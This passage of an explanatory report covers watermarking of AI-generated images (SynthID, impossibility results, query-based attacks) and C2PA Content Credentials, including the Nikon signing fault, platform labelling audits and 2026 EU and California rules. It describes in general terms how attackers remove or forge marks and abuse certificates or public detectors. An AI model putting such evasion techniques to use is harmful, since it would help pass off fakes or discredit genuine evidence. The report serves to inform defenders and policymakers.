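This follows from the need to avoid false alarms. A useful reader flags only a tiny share of unmarked content, so it can treat only a tiny share of all acceptable versions as marked. The reader is therefore very unlikely to flag an altered version that no longer depends on the marked original. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about one such version in 1,000.

Even when the theorem holds, an attacker may need to make a very large number of changes and has to check the quality along the way. The theorem's assumptions may also fail for some content. A forger who needs a particular person in a particular place has fewer acceptable versions to work with than someone who wants a pleasant landscape. A mark can still deter people if removing it takes more effort than the fake is worth. The theorem also doesn't rule out marks that survive a fixed list of everyday changes,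 which is what DeepMind tested.

TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, which dates from around the time of SynthID's launch, reports that a team of researchers broke every watermark they tested in the laboratory. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that in 2025 another team removed marks more than half the time across several AI models, including SynthID. It gives neither the number of images nor a separate rate for SynthID. A developer also published code and claimed to have defeated SynthID, but Google has disputed the claim.

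An attacker may also forge a mark on a genuine photograph, which is a type of reversal attack. Such attacks make authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. DeepMind tries to prevent forgery by tying each mark to the content of its image, so that a mark copied from one image should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest that a company could keep a compact description of every image it generates and accept a mark only if the image matches a stored description. The company would have to store a vast number of descriptions, and chance matches would become more common as the collection grew.

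With watermarking, defenders also lose some of the advantage of moving second. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it cannot change the marks in billions of files already in circulation, so those marks have to withstand attacks that people invent years later.

### A reader that is both public and secure

Defenders of watermarking reply that most people never try to defeat a watermark. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein, quoted by TRAILS, sees watermarking as harm reduction because it can catch less skilled fakery even if sophisticated attackers evade it. His colleague Soheil Feizi doubts that watermarking is a good use of a company's resources. Goldstein's argument is stronger for hoaxes and careless sharing than for organized fraud, where one person who learns to remove watermarks can remove them for many others.

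Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind consider perfect security impossible and try to make large-scale attacks too expensive for anyone without access to the system's internal parameters. As part of that defense, they restrict access to the watermark reader, because each answer gives an attacker a little information about what the reader recognizes. A forger can also test files on a public reader before posting them, as with a public detector.

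A private watermark reader, however, is of little use to a voter or a small newsroom, and outside groups such as Full Fact couldn't check it. As a compromise, Google requires an account, sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. These rules slow an attacker down, but someone with several accounts can spread the work among them. Lee and Chang (2026) report in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* that Google has also announced an interface that lets other software query the reader.

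Lee and Chang showed how much such access can matter by breaking an earlier defense that its designers had proved secure only against attackers who could not query the watermark reader. They then built a watermark for diffusion models and proved it secure against attackers who can submit many queries in one batch. No efficient attacker of this kind can do noticeably better than random noise about 1.4 times as strong as the attacker's own changes.

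The new guarantee does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because Lee and Chang limit the size of the attacker's changes, while Zhang and colleagues allow any change that preserves quality. The guarantee also depends on secret keys and standard cryptographic assumptions. It does not extend to SynthID, which marks finished images, because the new scheme marks the random values from which a diffusion model starts. The proof covers only attackers who choose all their queries in advance, but a visitor to a public site can choose each file after seeing the result for the last one.

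## Content Credentials: signed records of where media came from

Content Credentials let anyone who makes, edits or publishes a file attach a signed statement about it. They can identify synthetic files, as SynthID marks can for some files, but they also give photographers a way to vouch for real ones. The signature relies on standard cryptography, so it does not get weaker as generators improve. Most of the problems arise in the devices that sign files and the platforms that pass them on.

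### From camera to reader

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera computes a hash, a short string calculated from the picture data by a fixed procedure. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another picture with the same hash. The camera then writes a manifest, the C2PA record of a file's origin and edits. It contains the hash, the camera model, the time and a statement that a camera captured the picture.

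The camera then adds a digital signature, which requires a pair of keys. It computes the signature from the manifest with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the manifest but cannot produce a new signature. A certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to its owner. In simplified form, for a picture x and a set of statements a, the camera computes

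h = H(x) and s = Sign(private key, a, h)

where H is the hash procedure and s is the signature.

At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture, so it no longer matches h. The editing software computes a new hash and writes a second manifest that lists the edits and refers to the first manifest. It signs the second manifest with its own key, and both manifests stay with the file.

A reader's checking tool computes the hash of the picture it received and compares it with the hash in the newest manifest. It then verifies the signature with the public key and checks that the signer is on its trust list, which names the signers whose certificates it accepts. If all three checks succeed, it displays the picture's history.

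A valid result proves that the file has not changed since this signer signed it. The flood could still have happened somewhere other than where the caption says, someone could have staged the scene, and the statements in the manifest could be false. The reader doesn't have the uncropped picture, so has to trust the newspaper and its software that the editor only cropped and brightened it. Young and colleagues at Microsoft add that a forger who can't fake a newspaper's signature may still get a certificate under a similar-looking name, unless whoever manages the trust list notices.

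### Recovering a lost manifest

A screenshot does not include the manifest, and some social platforms delete the manifest on upload. Young and colleagues examined whether a watermark and a fingerprint could make up for its loss. A fingerprint is a hash that tolerates small edits, often because the software computes it from a low-resolution version of the picture, so a lightly compressed copy can still match a database entry.

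They assumed that a company generates and signs a file in a secure data center, adds a watermark, and stores the manifest and the fingerprint. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool could get from the three methods after various attacks and errors. Twenty of these support high confidence. Their full list divides as follows:

| Best evidence available | Confidence | Combinations |
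|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file | High | 16 |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file | High | 4 |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does not match | Low | 10 |
| Only the fingerprint matches an entry | Lowest | 18 |
| None of these | None | 12 |

If the attached manifest passes every check, the tool needs nothing else. If the manifest is missing or someone has replaced it, the tool can read the watermark instead. A watermark has room for only a short identifier, which the tool can use to look up the full manifest in an online store. The tool then computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the stored manifest. This comparison also protects against forgery, because a watermark copied onto another picture would lead to a manifest whose hash doesn't match that picture.

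The study never assigns high confidence to a watermark without this comparison, because watermark detection is probabilistic and the picture may have changed since signing. Fingerprints are even weaker evidence, because two different pictures can share one, and an edit too small to change the fingerprint may reverse a picture's meaning. Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints for investigators who can compare the possible matches by eye.

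Some of the 60 combinations are far more common than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Most files today have never had a manifest, so they end in the bottom row. The watermark route also requires an exact copy of the signed content. It can work when a file has lost only its manifest, but if a platform recompresses the picture, the hash changes and confidence falls to low. Young and colleagues advise toolmakers to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. That would prevent many misleading labels but leave many reposted pictures with no public result.

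### When accurate records mislead

A reversal attack can succeed even if every signature is valid and every statement is true. In an example from Young and colleagues, an attacker uses an AI tool to fill or erase a minor detail in a real photograph. The tool accurately records that AI modified part of the picture. A crude checker reads only the watermark and labels the whole photograph as AI-made, which adds to the liar's dividend.

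The proposed remedy is to show which part of the picture changed, with a small copy of the original beside it, so that a viewer can see the edit was trivial. This works only if editing tools record the edited region, platforms keep the full manifest and viewers take the time to look. Young and colleagues deferred detailed studies of how people respond to such displays, so it is uncertain how many would look.

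In the opposite attack, someone uses a stolen certificate to sign a manifest that describes a synthetic picture as a camera photograph. A checking tool can reject the manifest only if someone has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. Ordinary metadata, such as the date that most cameras store in a photograph, is easier to falsify because no signature protects it. An attacker can change the date on a photograph of an old disaster to today's, and a platform that displays the stored date will show the false one.

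### Why signing on a device is weaker

The administrators of a secure data center control the signing program and have good reason to protect it from tampering, but on a personal computer, the owner may be the attacker. Most operating systems let the owner replace or modify any program, including the one that writes manifests. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the private key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorized program from using the key to put a valid signature on a false statement.

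Phones are in a better position because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the built-in restrictions and can confirm cryptographically that the expected program is running unmodified. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high confidence unless it has a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware that isolates the signing program and its key from the rest of the device.

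Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on August 27, 2025, and confirmed a fault on September 4. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, so because of one fault, honest photographers also lost the proof attached to their pictures.

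Revocation did not fully solve the problem. Cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing images until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the images. Nikon could not change those tools. Almost a year later, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the signing service was still disabled.

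Defenders of device signing reply that secure hardware makes keys harder to steal or misuse. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a certificate can also record how secure the signing device or program is, so a checking tool can treat a basic camera differently from a data center. Defenders also cite the coalition's conformance program, launched in 2025, which tests products and certificate authorities against the standard and governs the trust list, including revocations.

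These measures only partly solve the problem. Young and colleagues describe the security levels as already enforced in one passage but partly unfinished in another, and they found no guidance on how tools should show the levels to the public. Secure hardware also cannot guarantee that the data it receives is genuine. In the Nikon case, the camera itself signed the false picture, so nobody needed to steal a key.

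Camera makers are also working on this weakness. According to Sony, its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers only still pictures. In May, Canon (2026) introduced a system for news organizations that issues certificates and adds trusted timestamps. If someone steals a photographer's signing key, independent timestamps can help keep earlier pictures credible by showing that the photographer signed them before the theft.

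### What happens on social platforms

A record helps viewers only if the platform reads it and shows them the result. In October 2025 the investigative publication Indicator reported posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled the most, at 67%. YouTube labeled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

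Some failures began with the generator. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its meta.ai service did not seem to attach Content Credentials. It used an older, unsigned metadata field instead. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains that field, notes that Instagram recognized some of the resulting images while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Platforms also differ in what they display. When Young and colleagues posted a picture with Content Credentials, LinkedIn showed the credentials icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, labels appeared after the user chose to declare AI use.

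These audits tested whether platforms label synthetic media, so they don't directly measure how often a real photograph keeps its manifest. They suggest that deployment is currently a larger obstacle than cryptography. The generators came from three of the largest AI companies, and all five platforms had promised to label synthetic content. Labeling is much harder when a forger strips the manifest or uses a generator that adds none.

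In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for the public checking tools that new laws require AI companies to provide. Seven of the 13 companies they examined appeared to have none. Indicator reported that only one of the other six had a tool that recognized all the test images from the company's own generator. Cropping may explain some such failures. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication, cites a July Reuters test in which Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

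### Real footage without credentials

Most authentic pictures and videos carry no credentials, because people took them with older devices or a platform removed the record. Missing credentials are therefore currently almost no evidence that an image or video is fake, though that could change as adoption grows.

Suppose that half of a set of disputed pictures are fake, and that no fake has a valid camera manifest. If 5% of the authentic pictures have one, a picture without a manifest has a 51% chance of being fake, barely more than the 50% chance before the check. If 90% of the authentic pictures have one, the chance rises to 91%. Inferring that a picture without a manifest is fake is then useful on average, but it is wrong for the 10% of authentic pictures that lack one, and some of those may be the only evidence of a crime.

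Witnesses to abuses are especially likely to be in that group, because some have no device that can sign their recordings and others may fear that a record of the device, time and place will help the authorities find them. Leaving out personal details reduces the danger but gives a court or a reporter less to check. Young and colleagues want privacy to be central to provenance laws, with people free to decide whether to include their identity.

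The most trustworthy form of signing happens in a data center, which a witness may be unable to reach online during an internet shutdown or in a war zone. The witness can then sign only on the device, which is less secure. A tool that hides or downgrades all records signed on a device would penalize people who had no better way to sign.

A newsroom can verify a witness's video and sign it in its own name, because C2PA allows publishers to add a manifest long after capture. The signature shows that the newsroom vouches for the video, and the witness can remain anonymous. It doesn't independently prove where the video came from, so viewers have to trust the newsroom's checks. This approach also doesn't help with footage that no newsroom has the time or interest to examine.

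### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Businesses and other organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this, with special rules for art and satire. The disclosure duty does not cover personal, non-professional use.

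These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, and that deadline has passed. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amending law that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 but left the transparency duties in place, apart from the extra time for older systems. According to the law firm Cobalt, companies don't have to mark content that was circulating before August 2.

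The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. It requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for most images, audio and video, because its drafters found that no single method was sufficient. Signatories must also offer a free checking tool, and they have until February 2, 2027, to make these tools work together so that fact-checkers don't have to try each company's tool in turn. Fingerprints and detectors are optional, and the drafters did not consider detectors mature enough to meet the legal standard. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC argues that no other technology fits its description of signed metadata.

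By November 18, 2026, the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 103 that signed the part on marking. However, the code only encourages signatories that operate platforms to preserve metadata, so it does not close the gap found in Indicator's audits.

California's AI Transparency Act covers more of a file's journey. In AB 853, the California Legislature moved the Act's first duties from January to August 2, 2026, and added later ones for platforms and device makers. National Law Review's *California’s Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) still gave the same phases in July:

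- *Since August 2, 2026:* AI providers with at least a million monthly users must offer a visible label, embed a hidden one and supply a public checking tool.
- *From January 1, 2027:* large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, preserve it where technically feasible and let users inspect it. Sites that host generators may not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the required labels.
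- *From January 1, 2028:* makers of cameras, phones and recorders must give users the option to include provenance data. The duty applies to devices first produced for sale in California from that date.

Young and colleagues object that some legislation requires more than is technically possible. California requires labels to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but a novice can remove a visible label, and a skilled attacker can remove even the best invisible watermark. They are right about the technology, but their criticism of the law is weaker because the requirement applies only to the extent technically feasible. Companies and courts will have to work out what that means in practice.

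Young and colleagues' concern about the 2027 platform duties may matter more. "Widely adopted" standards could include unsigned metadata that anyone can edit, so a platform might make a forged date or source look officially confirmed. But the law requires platforms to display data that "reliably indicates" whether a file came from AI or a camera, so they may be allowed to leave out unsigned data. Young and colleagues would prefer lawmakers to distinguish explicitly between secure and insecure records.
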